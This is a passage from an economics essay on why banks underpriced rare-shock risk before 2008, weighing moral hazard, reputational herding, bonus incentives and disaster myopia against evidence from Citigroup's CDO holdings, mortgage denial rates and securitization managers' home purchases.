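Depositors could undo this by charging for the risk. To cover an expected loss of 0.44 a year on deposits of 92, they would want about 0.48 percentage points more interest, and the owners would then pay for the whole shock. So moral hazard arises only if creditors don't charge for the risk, because they are insured, expect a rescue or are myopic themselves. An insurer could charge the bank for the risk instead, but Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter (2019), in *Foreseen Risks*, cite evidence that American deposit insurance has been too cheap.

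With such creditors, even owners who foresee the shock perfectly may accept each reduction in margins and capital that competition brings. In the earlier example, the bank cut its capital from 8 to 4 and then to 2 after two rounds of entry. After subtracting only their own share of the shock, the owners earn 0.84, 0.42 and 0.21 a year, which is always 10.5 percent of their capital. The share of the shock that falls on others rises from 73 to 93 percent.

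Limited liability explains underpricing only when the loss would exceed the bank's capital. If the rare event destroyed 6 of the loans instead of 30, the owners would bear the whole loss and charge for the risk in full. A myopic bank would still leave the event out of its loan pricing, because the event is rare.

Owners who understand the danger also gain from loans that fail together. Suppose the 30 vulnerable loans belong to five groups of 6, and each group has an independent 2 percent chance of failing. The average loss is still 0.6 a year, but the owners now bear 0.58 of it, since two groups seldom fail in the same year. They save 0.42 a year by choosing loans that all fail at once. A myopic bank might also end up with loans that fail together, but it would not choose them for that reason.

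The bank's franchise value, the future profits its owners would lose if it failed, instead raises the premium they want. If it is worth another 10 to them, the shock costs them 18, and they will want a premium of 0.36 points. Gomes and colleagues built a model in which this value rises and falls with the economy and bank managers always know the current chance of a crisis. In good times the franchise is valuable and managers protect it. As the danger grows, the franchise loses value while risky loans pay more, so banks move out of government debt and into those loans.

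In this model banks gamble most when they see trouble coming, whereas under disaster myopia they gamble most when they see none. Gomes and colleagues point out that the share of Americans who thought it was a bad time to buy a house peaked in 2007. All twelve of the large banks they studied bought back shares in the run-up to the crisis, and bank leverage rose from 2004 and much faster from 2006. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey covers households, not banks, and a bank that saw no danger would also have been happy to return capital to shareholders. The faster rise in leverage as conditions worsened is harder to explain by complacency alone.

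### Hiding losses until everyone has them

The managers who approve loans may have different concerns from shareholders. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, asked why lending standards change with the economy, when a profit-maximizing bank should make every loan worth making and refuse the rest. In his theory, managers are rational but have short horizons, and they care about how investors rate them now.

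Suppose a bank learns that some of its borrowers have put their loans into projects that will lose money. It can cut these borrowers off and report a loss, or it can keep financing them so that they go on paying interest for a while. If the bank would lose 4 by stopping today and 6 by waiting two years, its owners would be better off stopping. But if a rival has just announced a good profit, investors will take a loss of 4 as a sign that the manager is bad at lending, so the manager keeps financing the borrowers. Other managers with bad loans do the same, and their healthy-looking profits make it still harder for anyone to report a loss.

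This continues until the economy weakens. Once investors expect every bank to have losses, they learn little about a particular manager from a loss, so the banks all admit their losses and tighten standards at the same time. Economists call this herding: taking the same risks as one's rivals because failing with them is safer than failing alone.

Krainer (2006) notes in *Portfolio and Financing Adjustments for U.S. Banks* that the result assumes that banks can briefly disguise their earnings and that investors care more about managers' ability in normal times than in recessions, when they expect everyone to do badly. The first assumption seems safe enough, because banks have much discretion over when to call a loan bad. The second is plausible but less obvious, since a recession is also when investors could learn which managers had been careful.

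Rajan's theory predicts that banks will keep lending to borrowers they already know are bad, and will stop when other banks do. Disaster myopia predicts neither. In the quicksand that Guttentag and Herring described, banks also lend more to protect old loans, but their decision depends on the borrower's condition and not on what rival banks report.

Rajan tested the theory on New England's banking crisis of the early 1990s. Real-estate lending by the region's banks had grown at twice the national rate during the 1980s, and forty-six insured banks failed there in 1991. He found the evidence consistent with the theory's assumptions and predictions. This support is modest because it comes from one region and one crisis, and because the tightening has another explanation. Peek and Rosengren, in *Crunching the Recovery*, attribute the shrinkage of New England's banks to real-estate losses combined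 with regulators' stricter scrutiny of their capital. Banks that lost capital at the same time would have cut lending at the same time even if nobody cared about reputation. However, this account doesn't explain the boom, as Rajan's does.

A similar concern for reputation can affect loans that a bank has promised but not yet made. In 1999, American banks made 73 percent of their business loans under commitments, which are promises to lend later on terms partly settled in advance. The bank can usually refuse to lend if the borrower's condition has seriously worsened. In the model in *Banking Stability, Reputational Rents, and the Stock Market* (Thakor, 2001), refusing during a boom damages the bank's reputation. Few sound borrowers go bad in good times, so investors suspect that the bank misjudged this one from the start. In a slump, the bank can blame the economy for the borrower's decline.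 Banks in the model therefore knowingly lend to bad borrowers in booms and turn them away in slumps.

### Why a loss in a boom looks like incompetence

*Curbing the Credit Cycle* (Aikman, Haldane and Nelson, 2010) builds on Rajan's model to show how bankers' concern for their reputations can produce a boom across a whole banking system. In the model, all bankers' investments fail in bad times. In good times, skilled bankers always succeed and unskilled ones succeed only some of the time. Investors can see a bank's reported profits, but not whether its banker is skilled or whether times are good or bad.

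Suppose half of all bankers are skilled, unskilled bankers succeed half the time when times are good, and investors don't suspect anyone of hiding losses. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a banker is skilled, given the reported result and investors' confidence that times are good.

| Investors' confidence that times are good | Chance the banker is skilled, after a loss | Chance the banker is skilled, after a profit | Gain from hiding a loss |
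|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 51.3 points |
| 50% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 26.7 points |
| 10% | 48.6% | 66.7% | 18.0 points |

A loss in a slump barely affects a banker's reputation, which started at 50 percent, but a loss in a boom ruins it.

A banker whose investment has failed can admit the loss or take further risks that may hide it for now but cost more later. If the banker gives reputation a weight of γ and profit a weight of 1 − γ, and hiding always works for a while, then hiding is worthwhile when

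γ × (gain in reputation) > (1 − γ) × (extra cost of hiding)

Let the original loss be 1 and the extra cost 0.2. A banker who weighs reputation and profit equally will hide the loss in the first two rows of the table, where the gains are 0.513 and 0.267, and admit it in the third, where the gain is 0.18.

The bankers also affect each other. Investors see banks' good profits as evidence that times are good, so each bank that hides a loss makes them more confident, and the next bank then has more to lose by admitting its own. Aikman and colleagues quote John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that a "sound" banker is one who, when ruined, is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way with his fellows".

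When the economy is neither strong nor weak, whether bankers hide their losses can depend entirely on what they expect other bankers to do. Aikman and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that each bank observes the economy with a small error. Banks then take the risky course whenever the economy is better than a single threshold. The threshold falls if bankers care more about reputation, which Aikman and colleagues think happens when competition increases. In their simulation of 100 periods, the economy reached the threshold four times. Increasing the weight on reputation produced an additional large and persistent boom.

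The model predicts that banks' results will look alike in a boom, while unskilled bankers pass for skilled ones, and then spread out in the bust. Aikman and colleagues found this pattern among listed American banks, whose returns were significantly closer together during credit booms and closest in 2006 and 2007. A summary of the research on VoxEU, an economics website, reports that the results of large British banks also converged and then spread out sharply in 2008. But disaster myopia could also produce this pattern. Banks that have all stopped charging for the risk of a shock will report similar profits until it comes, then lose different amounts depending on their exposure. Evidence on whether bankers knew of losses behind their reported profits would better separate the two explanations.

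Aikman and colleagues also looked for credit cycles in twelve countries since 1880. A banking or currency crisis followed within five years of 57 of the 112 peaks they identified, or about half. A share that high could arise by chance, because the countries were in crisis between 10 and 25 percent of the time. If crisis years were scattered at random, between 41 and 76 percent of five-year periods would contain at least one. Real crises often last several years, which would lower these figures. Their regressions are more persuasive, because credit growth over the previous five or six years helped to predict banking crises.

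### Yearly bonuses and short careers

A banker who earns a yearly bonus may bear even less of the shock than the owners do. Suppose a dealmaker at the simplified bank receives a tenth of its profit, or 0.1 in a calm year. If the shock comes, the dealmaker loses the job and the next ten years of bonuses, worth 1 in total, but keeps those already paid. With a 2 percent chance of a shock each year, the dealmaker's expected loss is 0.02 a year, compared with 0.16 for the owners and 0.6 for everyone together. There is also a 90 percent chance of five years without a shock (0.98⁵), and by then the dealmaker may well be at another bank.

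Rajan returned to the subject of pay in a 2005 speech available from the IMF (2015). He noted that investment managers' pay rises a lot when they do well, falls only a little when they do badly, and depends on how they compare with their peers. A manager can beat those peers in most years by taking a hidden risk of a rare but severe loss, for example by selling insurance against a crash and reporting the premiums as profit until a crash happens. A manager can also avoid doing worse than the others by buying whatever they buy.

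If pay leads bankers to loosen standards, banks that defer bonuses for several years, or can reclaim them, should lend more carefully than other banks with the same beliefs about risk. Disaster myopia predicts little difference, because someone who thinks a shock is impossible doesn't fear losing a deferred bonus to one. Economists have used the 2008 crisis to test the role of pay.

### Why banks might want to fail together

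*Too many to fail*, by Acharya and Yorulmazer, shows how the prospect of a bailout gives banks a reason to take the same risks. If only a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, but if many fail, there are too few buyers, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. In their model the incentive is stronger for small banks than for large ones, so the problem would remain even if no single bank were too big to fail.

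In a simple example from the Minneapolis Fed's *Too Correlated to Fail*, banks can buy mortgages in Florida or New York. One of the two states will have a high default rate, but nobody knows which, so a prudent bank buys half in each. To add some numbers, suppose a bank with capital of 8 would gain 10 by putting everything in the right state, lose 10 by putting everything in the wrong one, and earn nothing by splitting the money. If it bets on one state, its owners gain 10 or lose their 8, for an average gain of 1. If every other bank has bought only Florida mortgages and the government will step in when they all fail, the owners might keep half their capital. Betting on Florida then gains them 10 or loses them 4, for an average gain of 3. New York mortgages are just as good a bet in themselves, but nobody will rescue a bank that fails there alone.

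A bank can also gain by taking different risks from its rivals, because if it survives when they fail, it can buy them cheaply. A careful lender that shrinks and waits is partly hoping for this chance. According to Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, banks in Acharya and Yorulmazer's earlier work choose similar risks only if the rescue is worth more to them than this gain.

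Farhi and Tirole model banks that fund themselves with short-term debt. In a crisis, the central bank can help these banks by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy. For instance, it makes some bad projects look worth financing, and it weakens the central bank's credibility. This harm is much the same whether few banks are in trouble or many, so the central bank will cut rates only if many are. A bank that borrows short-term when few others do can therefore expect no help. But it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," as Farhi and Tirole put it, because the safe bank gives up profit to avoid a danger that the central bank will reduce anyway.

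In these models, banks choose to hold the same risks even when equally good alternatives exist, and this should be more common where they expect rescues. Under disaster myopia, banks may also hold the same risks, but because they have all forgotten the same shock. A promise to let banks fail would not change the behavior of a bank that expects never to need help.

### Mild stress tests

Banks employ risk managers to resist dealmakers who want to take too much risk. Haldane described decisions inside a bank as an arm-wrestle between the two. When returns are high and risks seem low, the dealmakers start to win, and risk managers become what he called the poor relation. Guttentag and Herring had noticed the same shift in the international lending of the 1970s. A bank can therefore loosen its standards even when its risk managers have judged the danger correctly.

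Some years before the 2008 crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, began a series of seminars with banks about stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a bad scenario. At the first seminar, officials asked which scenarios the banks routinely used. The scenarios were very mild, and the officials asked why. Haldane thought the reason might be either disaster myopia or the difficulty of predicting how trouble at one bank would spread to others.

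One of the bankers offered a simpler explanation, which was that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, the staff would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in to save the bank and others like it. The other bankers stared at their shoes, and the officials were aghast. Haldane said in 2009 that the banker had been right on both counts.

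The story is good evidence that at least one banker could imagine a severe shock and had thought about who would pay for it. A purely myopic banker would have said the shock was too unlikely to test for. But it is a single remark, and Haldane reported it after the rescues had made it look like a correct prediction. The banker also didn't estimate how likely the shock was, and people who never run severe tests have little basis for an estimate.

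Later, when officials asked banks to test themselves against a severe recession, some replied that it would take months because they ran these tests only once a year, for the regulator. Haldane concluded that the banks were using stress tests to manage regulation and hardly at all to manage risk.

### How bad incentives and misjudgment feed each other

Limited liability reduces what disaster myopia costs a bank's owners. If managers put the chance of a shock at 1 percent when it is really 2 percent, a bank that bore the whole loss would undercharge by 0.3 percentage points, or $300,000 a year on $100 million of loans. With limited liability, the mistake costs the owners only 0.08 points, or $80,000 a year, which might not cover a good analyst's salary. The two causes also multiply each other's effect on the premium charged for this risk. Limited liability alone lowers the premium from 0.6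 to 0.16 points, and the halved estimate alone lowers it to 0.3, but together they lower it to 0.08.

Short horizons may distort lenders' estimates of risk. Krainer describes an argument by the economists Claudio Borio, Craig Furfine and Philip Lowe that lenders concentrate on returns and tend to ignore risk in a boom, when demand for loans is high and up-front fees are lucrative. In a recession they do the reverse. In this account, lenders misjudge risk because of their incentives.

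Myopic banks can also make gambling safer for banks that see the danger. Farhi and Tirole point out that some institutions may take on short-term debt because they misjudge the risk. The more such institutions there are, the more likely a general rescue becomes, and the more willing other banks are to take the same risk deliberately. Gomes and colleagues add that this deliberate risk-taking may go unnoticed more easily when some people neglect the risk. For instance, a regulator who has also forgotten the last shock is unlikely to ask why a bank is buying back its shares.

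A bank's yearly bonuses and promotions reward whoever makes the most loans in calm years, whether or not that person sees the risk. Those who don't see it may even have an advantage, since it is easier to persuade a credit committee of something one believes. After enough calm years, many senior managers will be people who never saw the risk. If their staff also have no reason to show them a severe stress test, they can go on believing that the bank is safe.

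## Citigroup in 2007 and the "still dancing" remark

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times*, "When the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated ..." He resigned four months later, as Citigroup faced billions of dollars in losses on mortgage securities.

Prince began the remark by saying he expected the boom to end, though it is often taken as proof that bankers thought it would last. He complained in 2010 that the newspaper usually left out that first sentence. He was also talking about a different business from the one that led to his departure, as he explained to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis (*Interview of Charles O. Prince*, 2010).

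### Loans to private equity firms

Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, and banks call lending for these purchases leveraged lending. Prince said the firms had pushed the banks until the terms were quite favorable to borrowers and quite unfavorable to lenders. He thought no large bank could stop making such loans on its own, and that the banks could not agree to stop together. If he had called his counterparts to suggest it, he said, lawyers would have told him he would go to jail.

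In the summer of 2007 Timothy Geithner, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, held a dinner for the heads of the main Wall Street firms and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson. In his memoir, Paulson dates the dinner to June 26 and recalls Prince asking whether officials could "order us not to take all these risks". When an investigator read this account aloud to him, Prince confirmed that he had asked the question. He remembered arguing that regulators should consider directing the banks to tighten up, because the banks could not do it individually and the law prohibited them from doing it as a group.

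Prince's position is very close to that of the careful lender in Guttentag and Herring's argument, who sees that the price is wrong and matches it anyway. It also explains why Prince would ask for an order that would bind his own bank, since the order would bind his rivals too.

Prince called it "impossible" for Citigroup to withdraw from leveraged lending alone, which is probably too strong. He mentioned "a number of reasons" without listing them. Leveraged lending was one part of a company with 350,000 employees, and Wells Fargo had given up some of its mortgage business and survived. Withdrawing might have been harder for Prince than for Citigroup. Every day he read an email comparing the investment bank's revenue with its forecast. On August 2, 2007, for example, the investment bank lost $49 million, which was $162 million below forecast. Outside analysts also published quarterly earnings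 estimates for Citigroup. A chief executive who gave up a profitable business would have had to explain the shortfall long before anyone could see the benefit.

Prince did not describe any response from the officials at the dinner. According to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, the Commission concluded that the New York Fed and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup before the crisis.

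### The securities that caused the losses

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pools bonds and divides the income from them into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one, called super-senior, loses money only after all the others have lost everything. Investors considered it even safer than an ordinary triple-A bond.

Suppose a CDO holds $100 of bonds and its lower tranches absorb the first $40 of losses, which leaves a super-senior tranche of $60. Each bond is a slice of a separate pool of mortgages. It loses nothing until the pool has lost 4 percent of its value, and it is worthless once the pool has lost 8 percent. If a fifth of the pools lose 8 percent and the rest lose less than 4 percent, the CDO loses $20 and the super-senior tranche loses nothing. But if every pool loses 6 percent, each bond loses half its value, so the CDO loses $50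 and the super-senior tranche loses $10. If every pool loses 8 percent, the CDO is worthless. The super-senior tranche is therefore very safe as long as mortgages go bad in only a few places at a time, but it can fail in a shock that hits the whole country.

Citigroup arranged many CDOs and kept the super-senior tranches of some of them. In written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), its former staff put the holding at about $43 billion in the third quarter of 2007. About $18 billion was in the tranches themselves, and the other $25 billion was short-term debt secured mainly by such tranches. Citigroup had sold debt of this kind to investors with a promise, called a liquidity put, to provide the money itself if they stopped buying.

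In November 2007 Citigroup estimated that these securities would cost it $8 billion to $11 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *Rubin says he learned late of Citi's risky bets* (2010). That is between a fifth and a quarter of the holding. The investment bank lost about $1.4 billion from 2007 to 2009 on the mortgages it held directly. Citigroup's North American business earned $13.4 billion in 2006 and lost $29 billion in 2008, but the 2008 figure includes losses of every kind.

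### A risk too small to count

Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he first learned of the super-senior holding in September 2007. It made up only about 2 percent of Citigroup's $2 trillion of assets. A holding of that size would equal a quarter of the capital of the simplified bank, which has 8 of capital for every 100 of loans.

He doubted that hearing about it earlier would have made any difference. He said that news of $40 billion of triple-A paper would not "in any way have excited my attention". A warning that it had a one-in-a-billion chance of going bad would not have been useful either, because "there is that level of chance on everything". He was applying the threshold heuristic, which would have been sensible if the chance had really been that small.

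In a June 2007 presentation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Citigroup left the super-senior tranches out of its total subprime exposure because the rating agencies put their probability of default below 0.01 percent. That decision depended on the agencies' estimate being accurate. At a probability of 0.01 percent, the expected loss on the $43 billion of tranches is at most $4.3 million, which Citigroup could safely ignore, but at 2 percent it could be as much as $860 million.

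Prince also vividly remembered David Bushnell, the chief risk officer, and others telling him that house prices would have to fall 30 percent nationwide before Citigroup had problems, and that this had not happened since the Depression. He was unsure when they said this, and he said it concerned the whole bank and not its CDOs in particular. Even so, the remark fits the availability heuristic well. His colleagues could name an example of such a fall, but it was some seventy years old, and they found its age reassuring.

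The stress tests drew on a much shorter history. Murray Barnes, a former Citigroup risk manager, described three of them to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The first replayed the market movements of every three-month period since the late 1990s. The second took the worst movement in each market and assumed that they all happened at once. Before September 2007, both would have shown zero losses on the super-senior tranches. Even the second test had no bad movement to apply to the tranches, because they had never lost money in the period it covered.

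In the third test, risk managers used their judgment to imagine a severe loss with only a 0.03 percent chance of happening. For the super-senior tranches, they assumed that the spread, the extra interest investors demanded for the risk, would widen by up to half. If the spread was 0.2 percentage points and the securities had five years left to run, widening it by half would reduce their value by about 0.5 percent, or $215 million on the whole holding. Citigroup's estimated loss for the fourth quarter of 2007 was at least 37 times as large. Barnes conceded that even this test had been "overly reliant on historical experience".

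Citigroup also seems to have known little about what was in the CDOs. In his interview, Prince called it inconceivable that the bank's traders had relied mainly on credit ratings. Three months later he wrote that relying on ratings and similar measures had been standard in the industry, and that he did not believe Citigroup had used its own models to evaluate the mortgage bonds inside CDOs. Guttentag and Herring treated this kind of ignorance as a symptom of disaster myopia.

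Moral hazard explains Citigroup's holding of super-senior tranches less well. Owners who want to gamble with other people's money need a large gain when the gamble succeeds, and these tranches paid very little. Nestor Dominguez, a former co-head of the CDO business, said their small returns and large size made it hard to find anyone to insure them. Staff pay may still have contributed, since employees could profit from arranging a CDO while the tranche left on Citigroup's books showed no loss.

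Competition probably helped draw Citigroup into CDOs, where it ranked first or second in the market. But a bank that kept the top, super-senior tranches only to match its rivals would still have worried about them, as Prince did about the private equity loans. Competition therefore mainly explains the loans, while disaster myopia mainly explains the super-senior holding. The traders and risk managers who knew about the holding were the ones who were myopic. If Prince did not know it existed until September, as he says, he could not have misjudged it before then.

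### Whether to believe Prince

Prince gave this account more than two years after he resigned, and both parts of it are convenient for him. If competition forced him to make the bad loans and nobody could have foreseen the mortgage losses, he was hardly to blame for the loans or the losses.

Paulson's memoir, which also appeared after the crisis, supports Prince's account of the request to regulators, but it refers only to "riskier practices" in general. Prince himself said in 2010 that the discussion had been about private equity.

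Prince's August 15, 2007 letter to Citigroup's directors is better evidence, because he wrote it before the CDO losses emerged. He warned them about the credit markets: "Whatever you have read, the reality is probably worse." He named leveraged lending and subprime mortgages as the two main problems, described Citigroup's subprime exposure as the more limited of the two, and did not mention CDOs. One would expect this from someone who was worried about the loans and unaware of the super-senior holding. He could have been hiding the holding from the board, but he would have gained little, since the directors were likely to find out.

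There is more reason to be suspicious of Citigroup's public statements. On October 15 it told investors that its subprime exposure was $13 billion, while a presentation to the board's audit and risk committee also listed $43 billion of super-senior tranches and liquidity puts. Prince explained that people at Citigroup regarded these as a different kind of asset, one extremely unlikely to lose value. His explanation agrees with the June presentation, but it is harder to accept for October, when the market was falling.

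Bank supervisors distinguished less sharply between the two businesses. In minutes from 2007, quoted at a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, they wrote that Citigroup's managers "did not fully appreciate" the market risk of either the super-senior tranches or the "leverage loan pipeline", the loans that Citigroup had agreed to make and probably expected to sell to investors. Prince could have known that the terms were bad and still underestimated how many of these loans Citigroup would be left with when the investors withdrew. Guttentag and Herring described the same mistake in their account of revocable commitments, so the private equity loans may reflect some misjudgment as well as competition. The minutes do support Prince on the CDOs, whose size surprised many senior managers and directors.

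But Prince was wrong to say that no one saw a problem with the super-senior tranches until October 2007. *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes several people who had seen the danger in CDOs. The investment firm PIMCO stopped managing new ones, partly because the quality of mortgage securities was declining. The hedge-fund manager Michael Burry bet against billions of dollars of mortgage securities and financial companies' bonds. The financial newsletter writer James Grant estimated that a small fall in national house prices would cause losses even on triple-A tranches. Within Citigroup, Richard Bowen reported problems in 2006 with the checks on mortgages the bank bought from other lenders. Citigroup says it responded by dismissing the head of the group responsible and revising its procedures.

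These warnings weaken Prince's excuse and support the case for disaster myopia. Outsiders found the danger by studying the mortgages, so Citigroup's estimate of it was lower than the available evidence justified. The low estimate would have been bad luck only if nobody could have known about the danger.

When the market turned, Citigroup's managers disagreed about the risk of its super-senior tranches. Prince recalled that Thomas Maheras, who ran the trading businesses, insisted until his last day in October that the bank would never lose a penny on them. Bushnell and Gary Crittenden, the chief financial officer, urged caution. Prince's recollections of the meetings don't establish whether Maheras was protecting his record or believed what he said, as Guttentag and Herring's account of cognitive dissonance would suggest.

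It is also unclear whether earlier doubts among the risk managers would have changed anything. In February 2008 a federal bank examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote to Citigroup that "risk management had insufficient authority" (Columbia Journalism Review, 2011). In an internal memo in 2007, an OCC official had worried that committees too close to complex products would stop noticing slow changes, as had happened with real estate in the 1980s, and recommended occasionally sending the most extreme deals to Bushnell. That might have helped with some deals, but a super-senior tranche probably would not have been sent to him, because it looked like the safest part of a CDO.

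## What the evidence on the 2008 crisis supports

Guttentag and Herring admitted that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia, even after a shock. If a bank put the yearly chance of a housing crash at one in a thousand and then failed in a crash, it may have been careless, or its estimate may have been right and the bank unlucky. This is a serious objection to the hypothesis, because a believer can explain any crisis by saying that lenders underestimated the risk.

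A single crisis provides some evidence about how likely crises are. Suppose an economist considers a 2 percent and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a crisis equally plausible, and then sees one crisis in fifty years. The probability of that record is about 37 percent if the yearly chance is 2 percent and about 5 percent if it is 0.1 percent. By Bayes' rule, the economist should now give the lower figure a probability of about 11 percent. This is far from proof, and the bank may never have considered the two figures equally plausible.

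Guttentag and Herring compared their position to that of doctors who recognized many diseases by their symptoms before anyone could test for the cause. But loose lending in a boom could be a symptom of disaster myopia, limited liability, yearly bonuses, or the change in applicants that Dell'Ariccia and Marquez described, in which nobody is mistaken. Later researchers have therefore looked for behavior that would differ between lenders who misjudged the danger and lenders who saw it. The table below gives the simplest version of each prediction.

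| What a researcher can observe | If people misjudged the danger | If they saw it and lent anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of mortgage applications when new lenders arrive | Fall | Fall |
| Bankers' purchases of houses for themselves | Similar to other people's | Fewer than other people's |
| Average return on bank shares after a lending boom | Low or negative | Normal, if shareholders saw the danger too |
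| Executives' shares in their own banks before a crash | Kept | Sold |

### Mortgage applications where new lenders arrived

Researchers can use loan data to test whether lenders loosen standards when they face more competition, but not to show what the lenders believed. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008) studied more than 50 million mortgage applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006, using records that American law requires most mortgage lenders in such areas to publish. Over those years subprime lending almost tripled, to $600 billion a year, and its share of new mortgages rose from 9 to 20 percent.

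Their main measure of lending standards was the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders refuse. It averaged 18 percent for prime lenders and 50 percent for subprime lenders. They tracked changes in the rate within each area over time and removed changes common to the whole country. When the number of lenders in an area doubled, subprime lenders' denial rate tended to be about 5 percentage points lower. It also fell when more people applied for loans. For prime lenders, the number of competitors made no significant difference.

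They then looked at how lenders already in an area responded to newcomers. For every 10 percentage points of the subprime market that newcomers took, the established subprime lenders' denial rate was about 1.5 points lower. This effect is modest, since newcomers had an average share of 8 percent and the established lenders denied about half of their applicants. Among prime lenders the difference was only about 0.2 points. For the mortgage market as a whole, the estimate was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the draft describes it as a rise in denials.

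To check whether applicants had become more creditworthy, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues fitted a statistical model to lenders' decisions on about five million applications from 2000 and used it to predict refusals in later years. Subprime refusals fell further below the prediction where more lenders competed, which suggests that the lenders had changed and not only the applicants. But the data did not include credit scores, which matter a great deal in subprime lending.

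The denial rate is also an imperfect measure of lending standards. *Real Consequences of Bank Mortgage Lending Standards* (2016) points out that people may not apply when they think standards are tight. In a boom, when standards seem loose, more weak borrowers should apply. Lenders would refuse some of them, which would keep the denial rate higher than it would otherwise be. If so, denial rates probably understate how far subprime standards fell.

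A later draft, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), suggests that newcomers "forced" local lenders to cut their standards because the newcomers had cheaper funding. Their interest costs were 2.7 percent of their liabilities, compared with 2.9 percent for the established lenders. This 0.2-point gap is a third of the simplified bank's shock premium. A newcomer with cheaper funds can therefore undercut its rivals without misjudging anything, and the rivals face the same choice as they would if the newcomer were myopic.

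Newcomers may also have chosen areas where standards were about to fall anyway. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found almost no correlation between earlier denial rates and entry, and they controlled for house prices and local incomes. Newcomers could still have been responding to something the data did not capture, and the researchers warn in their draft against treating the estimates as proof of cause and effect.

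The journal version, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), appeared four years after the first drafts and has a different emphasis. Its abstract links the crisis to growing demand for loans. Denial rates were lower where demand grew faster, and lenders in those areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. The abstract doesn't mention new lenders or competition, which were both prominent in the drafts. This omission doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong, but I would not rely much on that result.

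The finding about demand fits the model by Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, but it would also fit myopic lenders who expanded wherever customers appeared.

Incentives seem to have mattered too. In the 2008 draft, subprime denial rates were lower where lenders sold more of their loans within a year of making them. Where the share sold was 10 percentage points higher, the denial rate was about 1.2 points lower before 2004 and 2.3 points lower from 2004 on. A lender who will soon sell a loan has less reason to worry about whether the borrower repays. But this doesn't explain why buyers were willing to take on those loans, or securities made from them.

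### Whether securitization managers bought houses

One popular explanation is that the people who packaged and traded mortgages knew the loans were bad. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what such people did with their own money. A banker might sell bad mortgages for a bonus, but has no such reason to buy an overpriced house.

The researchers sampled 400 people from the attendee list of the main American securitization conference in January 2006. Most were vice presidents and managing directors at banks, mortgage lenders and investment firms, and 16 worked at Citigroup. The researchers used public records to trace their home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010. They did the same for 400 equity analysts who worked for similar firms but did not cover homebuilders, and for 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

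If the securitization managers had expected a crash, they should have sold houses between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows how many transactions each group made per 100 homeowners.

| | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
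| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than either of the other two groups in all three years. Most of the yearly differences could be chance, but the 2005 difference between managers and analysts probably isn't, especially after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes. The managers were also no quicker to sell. They sold slightly more in 2007 and 2008, but apparently mainly because some had lost their jobs.

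The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California than around New York in 2004 and 2005. House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170 percent between 2000 and 2006 and later fell by over 40 percent, a much larger swing than New York's, so people who understood the danger should have been more careful there. Only 52 of the managers and analysts owned homes in Southern California, however, so this comparison is based on few people.

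Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. The managers' trades cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trades did. Within the securitization group, those at firms that sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those at firms that bought them, which counts against the theory that the sellers knew how risky the securities were.

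The managers had also become richer, which may be why they bought houses. Among those who bought, average income rose by 37 percent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 percent among the analysts. But someone who expected the mortgage business to collapse would have treated the extra income as temporary. The managers did not become more cautious relative to their incomes, since the average price they paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income. The income figures are noisy because they come from mortgage applications and probably leave out some pay.

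A manager who feared a crash might also have bought a house with a very large mortgage, planning to leave the lender with the loss. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this. The typical manager borrowed about 80 percent of the price, much like the analysts, and did not favor states where lenders can take only the house if the borrower defaults. Cheng and colleagues could not observe everything the managers owned, so some may have protected themselves by betting against housing stocks.

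An early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), also found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did. This suggests that someone outside the banks could have judged the market better, although the lawyers may have had local knowledge that a bond trader lacked.

The study makes it hard to believe that most of these managers thought a crash was likely and close, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they underestimated a small risk. Suppose a buyer thinks house prices rise by 8 percent in ordinary years, with a 5 percent chance each year of a 30 percent fall. The expected gain is still 6.1 percent, so the buyer may well go ahead. A manager who put the chance of a crash at 5 percent could therefore have bought the same house as one who put it at zero.

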